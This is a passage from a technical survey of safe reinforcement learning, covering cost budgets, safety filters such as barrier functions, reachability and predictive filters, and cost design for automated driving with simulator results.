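episodes, without constants and logarithms. This matches the known minimum for problems with no constraint at all, so learning with a constraint is essentially no harder when small violations are acceptable. If the final policy may not exceed the budget, the number becomes

|S| |A| H⁵ / ( ε² ζ² ),

where ζ is again the gap between the budget and the lowest achievable cost. In the same toy problem, with ε and ζ both 0.1, the first formula gives 4 million episodes and the second 40 billion. The second matches the minimum for a closely related problem in which the learner can test any action in any state at will. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely to remove much of the difference.

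### Learning from stored experience

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are *on-policy* methods, which learn only from data collected by the current policy. *Off-policy* methods also reuse older data, so they need fewer trips, which is an advantage when a real machine can do damage on each trip. But they tend to break their budgets more often. One reason is that the policy step favours actions with low estimated costs, including actions whose costs the algorithm has underestimated. Another is that off-policy methods often explore by trying promising actions without considering their cost.

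*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called COX-Q. To explore, COX-Q shifts the policy's usual action in the direction that looks most promising. While the estimated cost is within the budget, it shifts the action toward higher reward and stops where the estimate would reach the budget. For example, if the estimated cost is 8, the budget is 10 and the cost rises by 4 for each unit of change, the action can shift by at most half a unit. If the estimated cost is already over the budget, the method removes any part of the shift that would increase cost or reduce reward. It also uses several neural networks to predict the range of possible costs, and in some tasks it drops the lowest predictions to counter underestimation.

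In four tasks where robots had to walk or run without exceeding a speed limit, the budget was 5 violating steps per 1,000. COX-Q kept the cost near or below this for most of training and close to zero in testing. In five navigation tasks, the budget was 10, and the cost exceeded it early in training but eventually fell below it. Collisions with hazards are rare in these tasks, so the networks at first underestimated the cost. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation is a bigger problem here than how the robot explores.

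They also trained controllers in a traffic simulator with a budget of 0.01 and a cost of 10 for a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation. Without discounting, that allows one such event in 1,000 trips. They compared COX-Q with a PID version of PPO and three other off-policy methods (SAC-Lagrangian, CAL and ORAC), testing each for 2,000 trips per scenario.

| Method | Overtaking: collisions in testing | Intersection: collisions in testing | T-junction: collisions in testing | Crashes and road departures in training, all scenarios |
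|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 331 | 183 | 195 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions in two scenarios and nearly the fewest in the third, where ORAC failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 trips in time. But two collisions in 2,000 trips would use up the budget, and every method exceeded it by a factor of at least six in every scenario. Li and colleagues set the budget this close to zero to make the methods reduce collisions as far as possible. They trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences between the off-policy methods may be due to chance.

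### How often algorithms meet their budgets

With looser budgets, the average cost usually ends up near the target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) ran PPO-Lagrangian on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 20. The average cost was between 18.5 and 20.8 in every task, and within the budget in four. In two of the six tasks, though, the robot earned almost no reward because the budget was too strict for it to do the task.

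*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison of seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The methods included PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and CRPO, which has no multiplier and instead improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the budget and reduces the cost when it is not. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and most results cover ten runs. A policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

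A constrained policy can have a lower average cost than an unconstrained one and still have very costly episodes about as often. *Saute RL* reports the costs of individual episodes as a simulated car learned to reach a goal among hazards. The average cost was 16.8 for CPO, 16.7 for a Lagrangian method and 13.7 for its PID version, compared with 19.9 for a controller that ignored the constraint. But about one episode in ten had a cost of around 50 or more, both with each of the three constrained methods and without any constraint. Sauté RL, which includes the remaining budget in the state, had an average cost of 0.2, and at least 99 per cent of its episodes had zero cost. Its average task reward was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for the other three constrained methods.

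## Blocking unsafe actions at every step

When a limit has to hold at every step, designers usually add a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Deciding which actions are safe is difficult because looking one step ahead is not enough.

Suppose that a robot moves towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

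v² / (2b) = 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m,

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. At 1.0 m from the wall, the robot has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Even under full braking it reaches the wall at 0.5 m/s. A filter that asks only whether the next tenth of a second brings a collision would find nothing wrong at this point. It would let the robot keep its speed until the wall was 0.1 m away, and the robot would then hit it at about 1.4 m/s.

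### Working backwards from the end

Shi and colleagues give each transition a safety value c(s, a, s′), which must not exceed a limit c̄. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of breaking the limit at that step, and a state unsafe if all its actions are unsafe:

min over a of [ max over possible s′ of c(s, a, s′) ] > c̄.

As in the k* calculation by Castellano and colleagues, the maximum assumes the worst luck and the minimum the best response. But this definition covers a single step, so it catches the robot at 0.1 m from the wall and not at 1.0 m. To find the earlier states, their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the last step of the episode. It allows action a in state s at step h only if

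1. the estimated safety value is within the limit for every possible next state, and
2. every possible next state is already in the safe set for step h + 1.

A state joins the safe set for step h if at least one action passes both tests.

For example, a robot moving along a row of floor squares toward a wall covers a whole number of squares per step and can change that number by at most one each time. If it is moving at three squares per step with two free squares ahead, it can slow to two and cross both without a collision, but at the next step it must move at least one square and hits the wall. The first backward pass removes the states in which every action causes an immediate collision, including a speed of two with no free squares. The second pass removes a speed of three with two free squares, because its only collision-free action leads to a state that the first pass removed. A speed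 of three with three free squares stays in the set, because the robot can move two squares, then one, then stop.

At the last step, any state that meets the limit counts as safe, even if the robot is about to hit the wall when the episode ends. A robot that keeps operating needs a stricter final condition, such as being at rest.

LSVI-NEW must build these sets while it is still learning which transitions are dangerous. Shi and colleagues assume that transition probabilities and safety values are both weighted sums of known features, so measurements of some transitions also give information about untried ones. Like OptPess-LP, the algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimates and starts with a policy already known to be safe. The safe set grows as the data narrow the margins. Because this caution could permanently prevent the algorithm from exploring further, it adds bonuses to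 the estimated value of actions when their safety, or the safety of steps before or after them, is still uncertain.

The designer chooses p, and with probability at least 1 − p, every step of every episode stays within the limit. As with the algorithms for cumulative constraints, this guarantee slows learning when there is little room to explore. Let Δ be the gap between the limit and the safety value of the known policy, minus an allowance for how much the safety value can vary between the possible outcomes of one action. Shi and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, every safe algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least H/(24Δ²), where H is the number of steps per episode, so halving Δ quadruples this minimum.

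Besides the safe starting policy, the algorithm needs a list of the states that could follow each action. The robot may enter an unsafe state if the list omits it, and the algorithm may permanently reject the best action if the list includes an unsafe state that can't occur. For a hospital robot, the list has to include a person stepping out of any doorway ahead, so the robot must pass every doorway slowly enough to stop.

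### Masks and projections

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) divides methods with hard guarantees into action masking, action replacement and action projection.

An *action mask* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If a robot has five possible speeds, the filter tests all five, and the policy picks from those that pass. The machine always executes the action the policy chose, which makes learning simple. Masks suit short lists of actions because the filter needs a model that can test every action. For a continuous steering angle, the designer has to describe the whole safe range instead.

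A mask is only as reliable as the test it uses to identify unsafe actions. If the test looks only one step ahead, the robot can reach a state in which the mask removes every action. A mask based on a safe set computed backwards always leaves at least one action, as long as the model is correct and the robot starts inside the set. Designers still need a default action, such as full braking, in case the model is wrong.

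*Projection* replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a safety layer that Dalal and others proposed in 2018, which projects actions to satisfy limits such as the maximum torque of a robot's motors. The layer predicts the limited quantity with a linear approximation,

c(next) ≈ c(now) + g(s)·a,

where a neural network learns g(s), the effect of each part of the action, from recorded data. If only one limit C is in danger, the nearest safe action has a simple formula:

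a_safe = a − max( 0, ( c(now) + g·a − C ) / (g·g) ) g.

Suppose a robot's casing is at 78 °C, its limit is 80 °C, and each ampere in either of its two motors adds 0.5 °C by the next step. The policy proposes 4 amperes for one motor and 2 for the other, which would bring the casing to 81 °C. The formula takes 1 ampere off each, so the casing reaches exactly 80 °C.

This layer needs data but no equations of motion. Its guarantee covers the next step and holds only if the prediction is accurate, so a prediction that is 1 °C too low lets the casing exceed its limit by 1 °C. To keep the robot from hitting a wall, the designer would have to limit a quantity that includes the stopping distance, not just the distance to the wall, because braking hardly changes that distance within a tenth of a second. If two limits conflict, or the correction is more than the motors can deliver, no safe action exists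 and the robot needs a fallback.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside a safe region and zero at its boundary. The method applies when the action u enters the equation of motion as a linear term, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and ẋ its rate of change. The filter then requires

∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)u ) ≥ −α h(x).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far inside the region, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave. At every control step, the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal, u_RL:

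minimise ‖u − u_RL‖², subject to the inequality above and the limits of the motors.

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has so few unknowns that a computer can solve it many times a second.

For the robot at distance d from the wall, a suitable function is h = d − v²/2, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If u is the acceleration, the inequality becomes u ≤ −1 + αh/v. With α = 1 and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter allows the following:

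| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.875 | 0.25 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 0.875 | −0.42 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.375 | −0.75 m/s² |
| 1.125 m | 0 | −1 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | −0.125 | −1.08 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

The robot has to start braking gently well before the last possible moment. At 1.0 m the quadratic program has no solution.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, warns that a suitable h is hard to find, especially around moving obstacles. The plain distance, h = d, fails here because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the action. Engineers can constrain higher derivatives as well, but the resulting filter may use only some of the machine's controls. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a quadrotor had to fly a loop under a 3-metre ceiling. A higher-order barrier filter used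 only thrust to keep it below the ceiling, because thrust affects height more directly than rotation does. The quadrotor never broke the limit, but it followed the intended path much less accurately than with the paper's new method. Policies trained with penalties or cost budgets still broke the limit.

The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. For example, if the floor is wet, the robot may be able to brake at only 0.8 m/s². If the filter then lets it travel at 1.5 m/s until it is 1.125 m from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 0.67 m/s. As a remedy, the survey describes adding a bounded disturbance to the model and requiring safety for every value within the bounds. Planning for 0.8 m/s² raises the stopping distance to 1.41 m, and the robot keeps this extra distance on dry floors too. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026),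 hand-designed filters are usually too restrictive and leave the controller an unreasonably small region to work in.

A machine may also start outside its safe region. *CALOS* (2026) tested a quadrotor filter with a 60° tilt limit from starting positions that were far off course and absent from its training. With the main version, the quadrotor exceeded the limit only at the start, for at most three steps in a row. With a Lyapunov-based method used for comparison, it tilted by up to 180° and exceeded the limit for up to 27 steps in a row.

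### Reachability

A designer who cannot guess a barrier function can compute one. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest forbidden state, counted as negative if s is itself forbidden. *Reachability analysis* solves

V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of [ min over possible s′ of V(s′) ] ).

V(s) is the smallest distance the machine will ever have, starting from state s, if it always takes the best action and everything outside its control goes as badly as possible. The states with V ≥ 0 are exactly those from which the machine can still stay safe. For the robot and the wall, V is d − v²/2 in continuous time, the same function as before.

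The filter can accept any action that is sure to keep V at or above zero and replace any other with the action that has the highest worst-case V, so it always returns an action. At 1.0 m from the wall, that action is full braking, which softens the impact but cannot prevent it. The guarantee covers only the events that the model includes.

The drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 grid points for each number in the state, the wall problem needs 10,000 values, but a quadrotor described by ten numbers needs 10²⁰. One alternative is to compute only what the machine could reach from its current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* does this for all available actions at once, then picks the safe action closest to the policy's proposal.

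Another option is to train a neural network to approximate V or the filter itself, but then the proof no longer holds. Such a filter can still work well. *FAITH* (2026) trained a new policy with a previously learned, fixed filter and reports safety rates of 99.98 and 100 per cent in two environments.

### Recovery policies and predictive filters

A *recovery policy* is a second controller that ignores the task and brings the machine to safety. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates one step of it followed by the recovery policy. Suppose the robot is 1.3 m from the wall, moving at 1.5 m/s, and the learned policy proposes to keep that speed for a tenth of a second. The robot would be 1.15 m away and could stop with 2.5 cm to spare, so the filter accepts. If the learned policy proposes the same action again, the robot would end up 1.0 m away, too close to stop in time, so the filter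 rejects the action and brakes at once.

This check needs a simulator but not a full map of the safe states. It can be too strict if the recovery policy is poor. For example, a robot whose recovery policy only brakes will stop in front of an obstacle it could have steered around. When no good simulator exists, a neural network can estimate the probability of a future violation, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate passes a threshold. This version gives no hard guarantee, and the network needs examples of dangerous situations to learn from.

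Researchers at TU Dortmund adjust the check's strictness to the system's uncertainty, so that the backup controller intervenes less often when predictions are reliable. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first searches for an action that is close to the proposed one and safe according to a learned estimate. It uses a learned recovery policy only if that search fails.

A *predictive safety filter* plans a new escape route at every step. It borrows from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the first step and then plans again. The filter solves

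minimise ‖u₀ − u_RL‖² over the plan u₀, …, u_N₋₁,

subject to every predicted state meeting the limits, and the last one lying in a *terminal set*.

In the terminal set, the machine can stay safe indefinitely, for example by standing still. If a valid plan exists now and the model is right, one will also exist at the next step, because the machine can follow the rest of the current plan and then stay in the terminal set. Control engineers call this *recursive feasibility*. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the solver finds no solution, the machine can follow the rest of its previous plan.

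The number of planned steps can limit performance. If a robot can brake at 1 m/s² and plans ten 0.1-second steps, it can plan a complete stop only from 1 m/s or less. The filter will therefore keep it at or below that speed, even in an empty hall, unless the designer finds a terminal set that includes moving states.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) explains that the filter, unlike grid-based reachability, never computes the whole safe set. This avoids a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) warns that the solver may not find a feasible solution in time, and that terminal sets are often hard to construct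 for complex systems. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the terminal set also depends on the obstacles, so a set computed for one building may be wrong in another.

The model itself may be learned. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a neural network that predicts how the machine will move and how uncertain each prediction is. Its filter builds on robust control, in which every state that could result from a planned step must meet the safety limits.

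### A feasible set computed in advance

Planning can be too slow for a controller that acts hundreds of times a second. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) do the planning before training. They use a mathematical model of the machine to calculate and store the set of state and action combinations that still leave a way to satisfy the constraints. This excludes states that break a limit and states beyond a "point of no return", from which a later violation is inevitable. During training and afterwards, the filter projects each proposed action onto this set.

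Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory rig with one degree of freedom and nonlinear dynamics. The controller learned on the physical rig, and they report that it explored safely and converged stably to a policy.

The combinations are easiest to check for a machine with one degree of freedom. If each combination consists of an angle, a speed and a motor command, with 100 possible values for each, there are a million to check. An arm with seven joints has seven of each, so the same resolution would give 10⁴² combinations. A machine with many joints would need a more compact description of the set, and the set would still be only as accurate as the model.

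*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also avoids heavy planning in operation. MPC sets bounds on the actions during training. After training, a much simpler filter replaces it, using limits on how fast the system's behaviour can change. On a model of a flexible aircraft wing, the method coped better with disturbances and used less actuator effort.

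In all these methods, the safety guarantee comes from the filter, not the learned policy. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing feasibility theory for MPC applies only to policies that solve a particular planning problem. A partly trained neural network does not solve such a problem, so training it alongside the filter can't give it the guarantee.

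### How a filter changes learning

With replacement or projection, the machine may execute a different action from the one the policy proposed. At 2.0 m from the wall, the barrier filter changes proposed accelerations of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s² all to −0.42 m/s². Since the result is the same, the learning algorithm gets no information about which proposal is better. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes this problem and a related one, which affects the many algorithms that improve a policy by calculating how a small change in the action would change the outcome. When the filter switches to a fixed fallback, a small change in the proposal has no effect, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

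The algorithm must also keep track of which action it is evaluating. If the safety filter replaces "accelerate" with a gentle stop, and the algorithm records the stop as the result of accelerating, it learns something false. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains its value estimates on the executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) proves that a policy with some randomness can still learn correctly when its actions are projected onto a safe set. The algorithm adjusts the probability of the proposed action according to how well the executed one turned out.

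*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. In the first case, an ordinary learning algorithm sees only its own proposed actions and their results. In the second, the algorithm takes the filter's correction into account when it updates the network.

A policy may come to depend on the filter. If the filter always stops the robot in time, a policy can drive at full speed towards every wall and lose little reward, but it will crash if someone later removes the filter. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that interventions can also cause bad behaviour while the filter is in place, such as abrupt braking and aggressive steering. Its method changes an action early if it would probably trigger an emergency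 intervention later.

Training with the filter can also teach the policy to avoid interventions. When *FAITH* trained a policy without the filter acting on the machine, the reward fell because the policy had not adapted to the filter. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn. In an experiment with a drifting car, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) found that the filter's corrections became smaller during training.

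An adaptive controller may work against the safety filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a flight controller that corrects any difference between the aircraft's motion and a reference model. If the filter changes a command, the controller can treat the result as a disturbance and push harder in the direction the filter blocked, which may make the aircraft less stable. The paper's solution is to include the filter's changes in the reference model so that the controller doesn't counteract them.

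*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering during training need not limit how good the final policy can be, contrary to what many researchers believe. A policy trained and used with the same filter can achieve as much reward as the best safe policy, provided that the filter allows every action that keeps the machine safe. A stricter filter may block actions that the best safe policy would take. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this effect in an experiment that removed one term from the training of a filter for balancing a pole on a cart. The filter still worked well, but control performance fell because the filter had become too restrictive.

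### Using a filter and a cost budget together

Filters and cost budgets suit different limits, so a designer can use both. A hospital robot might have a filter that prevents collisions with walls, since one bad action can cause a collision and a simple model predicts it well. It might also have a budget for how often it passes close to people on each trip, since these passes depend on where people walk and an occasional one is acceptable.

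The combination needs no new theory if the filter is fixed, because the filter can then be treated as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the outcome is that of the filtered action. The problem is still an ordinary CMDP, with different transition probabilities, and primal-dual learning can adjust the penalty for close passes as before. The filter may make the budget easier or harder to meet. For example, it might make the budget harder to meet by steering the robot away from a wall and closer to a person.

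The designer can also treat interventions as a cost. If the cost is 1 whenever the filter changes an action and the budget is 2 per trip, the multiplier rises until the policy needs the filter no more than twice a trip on average. Like close passes, interventions give the algorithm more events to learn from than collisions do. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* penalizes proposed actions that break the barrier condition, using a fixed weight instead of an adjustable multiplier. The penalty makes interventions less frequent but does not enforce the constraint, so the filter stays in place. A tight intervention budget can make the robot too cautious, since it could meet the budget by staying far from every wall.

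If the filter is learned, the size of the penalty for a violation matters again. *FAITH* found that cutting the maximum training penalty to a quarter of its value made the system less safe and increased the worst harm. A fixed, proven filter avoids this problem but cannot respond to events that its model leaves out. A cost function that counts actual collisions will eventually reflect such events, but only after a collision has occurred.

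## Automated vehicles

A driving controller trained in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) learns to avoid only the outcomes its cost function covers. Designers can express "no collision" as a cost in several ways, and each leads to different driving. In simulated tests, constrained training often reduces crashes substantially, but crash rates usually remain far above those of human drivers.

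### Four ways to write "no collision"

The most direct cost is an indicator that is positive when the car hits something and zero otherwise. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) assigns a cost of 2 to a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian and another 2 to leaving the drivable area. With a collision cost, the designer doesn't have to choose a minimum safe distance. However, the learner gets no warning from near misses, because passing a cyclist with five centimetres to spare has the same cost as passing with two metres. It can learn from this cost only by crashing, so it has little to learn from once crashes become rare. If the trip continues after a collision, the total cost also depends on how long the contact lasts.

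*Time to collision*, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, gives an earlier signal. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of four seconds. A designer might assign a cost whenever this falls below three seconds. However, a policy trained on this cost alone can learn to tailgate, because the cost doesn't penalize a small gap between vehicles moving at the same speed. If both cars travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 10 m, the time to collision is infinite and the cost is zero, yet the rear car will probably hit the front one if the front one brakes hard.

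A minimum distance prevents tailgating, but the right distance depends on speed. A gap of 30 m is short on a motorway and absurdly long in a queue at traffic lights. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a study first presented at a 2023 conference, therefore combine distance and speed in a *safety index*:

φ = (σ + d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − k ḋ.

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle, ḋ is its rate of change, d_min is the minimum distance, and the designer chooses σ, n and k. A positive φ means that the state is unsafe. The index rises when the gap is short or closing fast. The cost then depends on how φ changes from one state s to the next, s′:

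c = max( φ(s′) − max( φ(s) − η, 0 ), −0.1 ).

If the car is in a safe state, its next state must also be safe. If it is in an unsafe state, it must reduce φ by at least a small amount η. When another driver cuts in front, the cost is therefore zero as long as the car restores the gap quickly enough. For example, if φ is 5 and η is 0.5, the next φ should be at most 4.5. A value of 5.2 exceeds that limit by 0.7, so the cost is 0.7.

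The cost can also be negative, down to −0.1, so seven comfortable steps can cancel that 0.7 if discounting is ignored. Such offsetting makes little sense for collisions. Fischer and colleagues added the floor to keep the policy from becoming too conservative, and it limits the credit for each safe step without removing it.

Departures from the lane or road are easy to measure, and constraining them stops the car from avoiding traffic by driving on the verge. If the constraint is too strict, it also prevents the car from swerving around an obstacle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this manoeuvre on a slippery road, where a car can miss the obstacle and then spin. It combines the clearance between the outlines of the car and the obstacle with a measure of whether the car's sideways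 slide and rotation remain stable.

Their cost is based on reachability analysis. A neural network estimates V, the worst future violation of either limit if the car responds as well as it can. The cost is zero while V is at or below zero, then rises in proportion to V up to a maximum of 1. The car therefore incurs a cost once it can no longer avoid violating a limit, which may be well before a collision.

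### What the constrained controllers achieved

| | Jiang and colleagues | Fischer and colleagues | Keswani and Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Model of a real passenger car | highway-env | MetaDrive, replaying recorded traffic |
| Scenario | Stationary obstacle on a slippery road | Three-lane highway | City driving from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets |
| Cost | Learned reachability value, from 0 to 1 per step | Change in the safety index | 2 for a collision, 2 for leaving the road |
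| Budget | 1.0, discounted | Not stated | Not stated |
| Baselines | Cost without look-ahead; standard multiplier | Constrained learning alone; MPC alone | Five constrained methods without the added predictor |
| Failures with the best method | No collisions in ten runs | Collision or road exit in 21.5% of episodes in light traffic, 35.3% in dense traffic | Road exit in 9% of Waymo scenarios; no separate collision rate |
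| Success with the best method | 100% | No separate rate | 93% on Waymo, 92% on nuPlan |

Jiang and colleagues learned V from real driving. Five professional test drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car, and mirroring and shifting the recordings produced about 4.4 million samples. The controller then learned in simulation to steer around an obstacle 40 m along the road and return to its lane, while a separate system controlled the speed. With the simulation's friction coefficient of 0.3, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 38 m to stop, so braking alone would leave almost no margin.

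They compared three versions of the controller. The first used the look-ahead cost and a PID-controlled multiplier, the second replaced the look-ahead cost with one based only on the present state, and the third replaced the PID control with the standard multiplier update. None of them hit the obstacle, but they reached the target beyond it, without leaving the road or turning too far, in 100, 70 and 90 per cent of runs respectively. Looking ahead seems to have helped the car recover after the swerve, although with only ten random seeds a difference of three runs could be chance. If each seed was one run, as the round percentages suggest, ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

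It is also unclear how much the constraint contributed. The reward already included penalties for collisions, leaving the road and turning too far. In the tests, the highest value of V averaged below zero for all three versions, so a typical run used none of the budget of 1.0. Nothing keeps a multiplier above zero when the cost is that far below the budget, so much of the effect may have come from the fixed penalties by the end of training.

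Fischer and colleagues used a constrained policy to help a conventional planner based on model predictive control (MPC). The planner saves time by searching only for small improvements to its previous plan, so it can miss a better but very different manoeuvre. The learned policy suggests a new trajectory, and the planner searches near that one instead. Over 1,000 episodes in light traffic, the vehicle collided or left the road in 21.5 per cent of episodes with this combination, compared with 30.8 per cent with the constrained policy alone and 62.5 per cent with the planner alone. In dense traffic, the figures were 35.3, 54.0 and 78.8 per cent.

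The planner had a poor record despite its explicit collision constraints. These constraints worked as penalties, because the planner was allowed to violate them so that the solver would always find a plan. The simulated traffic was simpler than a real motorway in that other cars never changed lanes, but harsher in that they reacted to the controlled car only after it had entered their lane.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested whether constrained methods improve when the controller receives a forecast of danger along with its sensor data. A neural network predicts how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. They trained five existing methods with and without the forecast on 5,000 scenarios from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 others.

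The results depended on the method and the data. On Waymo scenarios, the success rate of a trust-region method with a PID multiplier rose from 67 to 92 per cent, while its average cost stayed about the same. The success rate of P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO, rose from 89 to 93 per cent, and its average cost fell from 1.96 to 1.25. But the success rate of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) fell from 88 to 82 per cent. On nuPlan, CRPO without the predictor had the best success rate, 92 per cent, and adding the predictor lowered it to 74 per cent.

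This study counts a scenario as a success if the car reaches its destination, even if it left the road on the way. The trust-region method with the predictor succeeded in 92 per cent of Waymo scenarios and left the road in 12 per cent, so it did both in at least 4 per cent. Replaying the recorded human driving in the same simulator gave an average cost of 0.16, compared with 1.15 for the best learned controller.

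The measured safety also depended on how closely the test traffic resembled the training traffic. CRPO without the predictor had an average cost of 2.61 on Waymo scenarios after training on Waymo, but 7.61 after training on nuPlan. Fairly low noise in the distance readings similarly raised CPO's cost from about 2 to more than 10, but the cost stayed below 3 when the controller also received the predictions. Meeting a cost limit in training is therefore weak evidence that a controller will meet it on another city's roads or in heavy rain.

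### Rules that override the learner

Two other recent studies put the main safety mechanism outside the learner and use a constrained method as a baseline. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses an action mask in the CARLA simulator. At each step, the mask checks whether the car could still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible, and makes similar checks for the vehicle behind and those in the next lane. The car can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes, and the mask blocks whichever of these actions are unsafe.

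*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a control barrier function to correct the car's steering and acceleration at junctions without traffic lights. The policy learns to maximise the average return in the worst 25 per cent of outcomes, with a penalty of 50 for a collision. The researchers tested it in highway-env on random routes and on left turns through dense traffic.

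| Test | Failures with the Lagrangian baseline | Failures with the rule or filter |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 3.1% | 0% |
| Merging | 42.9% | 0% |
| Exiting | 60.0% | 0% |
| Two-lane road, forced lane changes | 62.1% | 7.1% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 51.3% | 4.6% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 35.8% | 7.3% |
| Junction, random routes | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Junction, dense left turn | 23.1% | 7.9% |

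The first six rows, from Yan and colleagues, cover collisions. The last two, from Li and colleagues, also cover breaches of traffic rules. With the junction filter, the vehicle reached its destination on 92.3 per cent of random routes and in 86.3 per cent of dense left turns, compared with 74.5 and 67.8 per cent with the Lagrangian baseline.

These differences probably overstate the advantage of rules. The Lagrangian baseline never took the exit successfully in the exiting test, so it had apparently failed to learn the task. A well-tuned constrained method might do much better. Still, the rule seems effective, since a simpler controller that also checked each action for safety avoided collisions in at least 99.7 per cent of episodes on all three ordinary roads. The rule also protects the car during training. The masked controller had no collisions while learning, whereas the Lagrangian one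 was collision-free in only 18.6 per cent of its training episodes for the exiting task.

The rule works less well when other drivers behave badly. In the tests with forced lane changes, where a nearby car may suddenly move into the controlled car's lane, the masked controller collided in 4.6 to 7.3 per cent of episodes on the roads in the table and in 13.4 per cent on a three-lane road. If the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and a vehicle blocks the next lane, no good action remains, and the mask allows only "keep speed".

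One weakness of the junction filter is that it assumes other vehicles keep a constant velocity. Another is that it relaxes the barrier condition whenever the policy's uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which is most of the time. This avoids needless braking, but the usual proof that the car cannot leave the safe region does not cover the relaxed condition. A badly approximated filter may not help at all. One baseline, which projected each action onto a linear approximation of the safe set, had violations on 22.5 per cent of random routes, compared with 21.1 per cent for a controller with no separate safety mechanism.

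### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the premise that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a collision. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. An almost-sure constraint against all collisions would therefore have no feasible policy, except perhaps one that keeps the car parked.

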